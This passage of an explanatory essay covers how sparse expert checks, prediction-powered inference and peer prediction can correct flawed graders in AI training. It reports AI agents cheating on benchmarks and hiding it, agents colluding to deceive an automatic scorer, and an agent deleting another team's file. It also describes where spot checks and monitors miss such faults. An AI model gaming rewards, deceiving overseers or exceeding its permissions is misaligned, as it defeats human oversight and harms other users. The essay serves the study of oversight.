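to the reward for each output. In the example, this is 99 × 0.25, or about 25, so the reward typically strays from its average by about 5, ten times the error that the correction removes. At a 10% checking rate, it would stray by 1.5.

This applies Becker's idea of rare checks and large fines to training. Halving the checking rate doubles the correction but doesn't change the average reward. Because a model has no savings to lose, the company can set a reward of −49.1 and doesn't have to compensate the model for risk. However, the noise in the rewards means that training needs more computing time. Suppose the true quality of outputs has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the grader is typically off by 0.2. At a 1% checking rate, the variance of the reward is then 45 times what it would be if the expert scored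 every output, so the company needs about 45 times as many attempts to measure average quality equally well.

Engineers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, which can reintroduce limited liability. If the lowest reward allowed is −5, the authoritative report earns 0.84 on average, and the correction mostly disappears.

Penalties also affect models differently from people. Ada can change her behavior as soon as she hears about a penalty, but training changes a model only through the rewards its outputs receive. If a model invents a source in one output in 10,000 and the expert checks 1% of outputs, only one output in a million is penalized for it. A fault that rare may remain after training, however large the penalty.

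More common faults are easier to train away. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.6 from both the grader and the expert, while a trick gets 0.9 from the grader and 0.5 from the expert. Without checks, training favors the trick by 0.3. With the correction, it favors honesty by 0.1 on average, but noise obscures this at first. The difference reaches twice its standard error after about 6,300 uses of the trick at a 1% checking rate, or 580 uses at 10%, which is about 60 checks in both cases. The number of checks therefore matters more than the rate, but at a low rate the model uses the trick many more times before the correction becomes clear. If a round of training contains 50 uses of the trick and the expert checks 1%, there is a 60% chance that the expert checks none of them, and that round makes the trick more common.

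In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which an agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but has to perform well in all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, lists five practical research problems, including goals that take too many resources to evaluate often.

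### What a good grader is worth

Statisticians use the same correction to estimate averages in *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method combines a small sample of true labels with easily obtained predictions for a much larger sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature on it.

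Suppose a company wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. An automatic judge marks 10,000 answers, and both the judge and experts mark another 200. The company takes the judge's approval rate on the 10,000 and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the experts' rate on the 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, and gives its variance.

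That formula shows how accurate a judge must be before it saves any expert time. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct. A judge that approves 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones disagrees with the experts 22% of the time. Using it makes 200 expert checks as informative as 224 without it, a gain hardly worth the trouble. A judge that approves 98% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones disagrees about 5% of the time, and makes the same 200 checks as informative as 860. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's predictions get, so that a poor judge does not make the estimate worse.

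*ABC-Align* (2026) brings prediction-powered methods into the training of language models. In training, unlike in estimation, the model's outputs change in response to the grader. If the model produces outputs that the grader overrates, training makes them more common, and the grader's average error grows. The corrected reward is still right on average, but it becomes noisier when the company most needs it, so a checking rate that was high enough early in training may later be too low.

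### How many checks it takes to see a fault

Before an expert can correct a fault, one of the checks has to land on it. If a share q of outputs has the fault, and the expert checks n random outputs and never overlooks anything, the fault escapes with probability

(1 − q)^n

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that this security company launched in December 2026, supplies some realistic values of q. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same tests. The last column below gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

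| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |

For rare faults, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so experts need more time to catch a fault in a better-behaved model. The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which would require 249 checks at the low end and 37 at the high end. A company's own tasks may also offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

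If experts check 373 outputs and find no cheating, the company can be fairly confident that the rate of cheating is below 0.8%. A million outputs could still include almost 8,000 cases. The checks must also cover every kind of task. A model that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others has a rate of 4%, but an expert who samples only from the other 24 will never see it cheat.

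Experts also miss some cheating. If an expert recognizes only half of it, a cheating rate of 4.1% requires 145 checks instead of 72. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, gives rates of attempted cheating between 7.8% and 14.1%, with attempts by GPT-5.4 in 67 of 475 runs. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case. The institute's staff review the runs by hand before publishing a result.

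The amount of cheating that checkers find may depend heavily on how thoroughly they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of all 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved it. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of runs and 3.4% of successful runs, but they covered different models, so thoroughness alone doesn't explain the gap. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a checker would need to check about 1,000 runs at the lowest rate but only seven successful runs at the highest.

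Some evaluators avoid the problem by planting loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) embeds them in coding tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. These loopholes work like gold questions and have the same weakness. A model that recognizes a planted loophole can avoid it and still use others, and the test can't count cheating that its designer didn't anticipate.

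### Scoring one model by how well it predicts another

If expert time is too scarce even for this, the company can compare models with each other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models and used it for both evaluation and training. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one answer, first alone and then after reading a second answer. Qiu and colleagues call this model the expert, but "predictor" is clearer here, since it doesn't judge whether anything is true. The model that wrote the second answer earns

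score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

Suppose the predictor gives Max's answer a probability of 0.2, and raises this to 0.5 after reading Ada's. Ada earns 0.92. If her answer were misleading and lowered the probability to 0.1 instead, she would lose 0.69. An irrelevant answer should leave the probability unchanged and earn nothing, much as blind agreement earns nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The models take turns in both roles.

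Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models is large and varied. Like earlier proofs of this kind, the first result assumes that each model has a single private answer to report, so it doesn't cover cases where models could instead report a signal that takes little effort to obtain.

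For the training test, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and hid the correct answers from the scoring system. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly gave worse results, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

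The result is impressive for so small a predictor, but the test favored it. Four copies of the same model supplied the answers, and only one was instructed to deceive, so most peers were honest from the start. Training on peer scores also had little effect on a model that had not first been made deceptive. The experiment therefore shows that the method can repair a deceptive model, but it doesn't show that the method can make an ordinary model more accurate.

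In the evaluation tests, larger models generally earned higher scores, as they should. Qiu and colleagues also gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer scores worked with size differences of more than 100 times, and often worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself and relies more on the answer it is given, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. They saw the same trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

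The method is less reliable when deceivers are numerous. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. Some arithmetic suggests why. If the predictor's probabilities are consistent, Ada's answer helps predict Max's exactly as much as his helps predict hers, so they earn the same from being compared with each other. Let h be this amount for two honest models, d for two deceptive ones and x for one of each. Then each model's total from the other three is:

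| Participants | Honest model | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest, one deceptive | 2h + x | 3x |
| Two of each | h + 2x | d + 2x |
| One honest, three deceptive | 3x | 2d + x |

When two of the four models are honest and two are deceptive, whichever kind of answer is easier to predict from another of the same kind scores higher. Deceptive answers can score higher if the deceptive models draw on the same plausible falsehoods. A much smaller predictor, with 360 million parameters, did better in the experiments, and its scores gave mixed results only when three of the four models were deceptive.

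By the same arithmetic, one honest and one deceptive model should tie. In tests with such pairs, the honest model scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Some other factor must explain the difference, such as inconsistent probabilities from the predictor, and a new predictor may not be inconsistent in the same helpful way. Weaker predictors also don't always do better, since the 81% came from a 7-billion-parameter predictor scoring 1.5-billion-parameter models.

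Results also vary by subject. The correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, scores from a predictor with half a billion parameters correlated with correctness at 0.19. The correlation was slightly negative with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion, while direct judging by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. Peer scores may therefore be better at exposing deliberate deception than at finding honest mistakes.

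Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs some trusted judgments, especially in subjects where they are hard to get. The proofs also leave out collusion. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

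### When models make the same mistake

Models can agree on a wrong answer without communicating. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given.

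Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would also attract people who had never met. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and compares that rate with a baseline that reflects how often each model is wrong and how strongly each question draws other models to the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks only at questions that both models got wrong, so that they don't seem alike merely because both are good. It found that mistakes overlap more when models have the same developer or underlying design, and also when both are more accurate. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by comparing models.

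Forecasts allow a comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If k forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation r, averaging them is as informative as using

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

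independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1, and a large crowd of them is worth almost 5.

Under peer prediction, shared mistakes have the same effect as a signal that takes little effort to read. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half the answers are "yes", and each model is right 80% of the time but makes the same mistakes as the other. The chance-corrected rule then gives each of them a score of 0.50, the same as students who grade by length. A third model that is always right agrees with the other two on 80% of questions and scores only 0.30. If the company trains the third model on this score, the model will learn the other two's mistakes.

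A company can choose peers from different developers, but models from three developers still made similar forecasting errors. Expert checks help as long as the experts don't make the same mistake as the models. In the yes-or-no example, 14 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one question that the first two models both got wrong.

### Where to spend the checks

Those 14 checks work because they are random. An expert with limited time will tend to look where mistakes seem more likely, such as where two automatic graders disagree. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 10,000 outputs. Both are wrong on 500, only the first is wrong on another 500, and only the second is wrong on a further 500. They disagree on 1,000 outputs, and one of them is wrong each time.

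If the expert checks 500 random outputs, the first grader will have misjudged about 50 of them, including 25 that both graders misjudged. If the expert checks 500 disagreements instead, the first grader will have misjudged about 250. But none of these mistakes will be shared, so the company could check every disagreement without discovering the 500 mistakes that both graders made. Since models' errors overlap so much, checking only disagreements probably misses the most important errors.

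Experts can also check the highest-scoring outputs, because training makes outputs like these more common. Suppose a trick appears in 1% of outputs and always puts them in the top 5% by score. An expert who checks at random needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of seeing the trick, but one who checks only the top 5% needs 14. However, the second expert misses good work that the grader scores too low to reach the top 5%. If the grader gives low scores to an honest "I don't know" or an unusual but correct solution, training makes such outputs rarer, and this expert won't see the grader's mistake.

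Checkers can also use a program to flag suspicious outputs. NIST, the US standards agency, used one to search records of AI agents' test runs and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that NIST reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases. DebugML describes a more active search tool, Meerkat, which groups similar runs and investigates suspicious groups. Meerkat found failures that are visible only across several runs.

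Tools like these are good for finding examples, but their results don't show how many they missed. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 10,000 runs and people confirm 80 of them. If a random check of 300 unflagged runs finds three more, the tool has probably missed about 100, which raises the estimated rate from 0.8% to about 1.8%. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the number missed could be as low as about 20 or as high as about 290.

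The company can combine random and targeted checks by checking some outputs more often than others. The reward is still right on average if every output has some chance of being checked and the company divides each correction by the probability of checking that output. Suppose the grader is typically off by 0.6 on a difficult tenth of outputs and by 0.1 on the rest. If the expert checks 5% of all outputs, the correction adds a variance of about 0.86. If the expert checks 20% of the difficult outputs and 3.3% of the others, the total number of checks is the same, but the added variance falls to about 0.41. The best checking rates are proportional to the expected size of the error, so the company needs a fair idea of where its grader fails.

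Targeting also changes what models do. In the audit that Kouremetis describes, the researchers added increasingly strict instructions against cheating, the strictest of which listed prohibited behaviors and warned of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. An expert who looked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

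### Tasks where checking is cheap

For some tasks, the company can check every attempt. For example, a proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. The company can run it on every attempt, so p is 1, the correction adds no noise, and the company doesn't need to measure agreement between models. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, but can do this once per question instead of once per attempt.

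Other exact checks cover less than they seem to. In many cybersecurity tests, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, and a program can verify with certainty whether the string is correct. But the program doesn't check how the agent got it. Kouremetis reports an average pass rate of 41.5%, which falls to 26.1% after excluding runs with cheating. Faisal describes an agent in Gray Swan's tests that had to free up space on a shared system and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check of free disk space would have counted this as a success. In such cases, experts can leave the result to the program and spend their time on how the agent reached it.

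Open-ended work, such as legal advice or a research proposal, has no such program, and experts often disagree about it. The correction formula then magnifies the expert's noise along with the grader's error. If an expert's scores vary around the consensus with a standard deviation of 0.2, this adds a variance of 0.04/p, or 4 at a 1% checking rate. A grader that is typically off by 0.2 adds the same amount. Having two experts score each checked output would halve the variance from their disagreements, but the company does better to spend the same expert time checking twice as many outputs once each.

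Adding more checks cannot remove a bias that experts share. The formula uses their average opinion as the truth, so if they all overrate confident prose, the corrected reward will train the model to write confidently. For this kind of work, the company may need to give experts more time per output, or wait until events show whether the advice was good.
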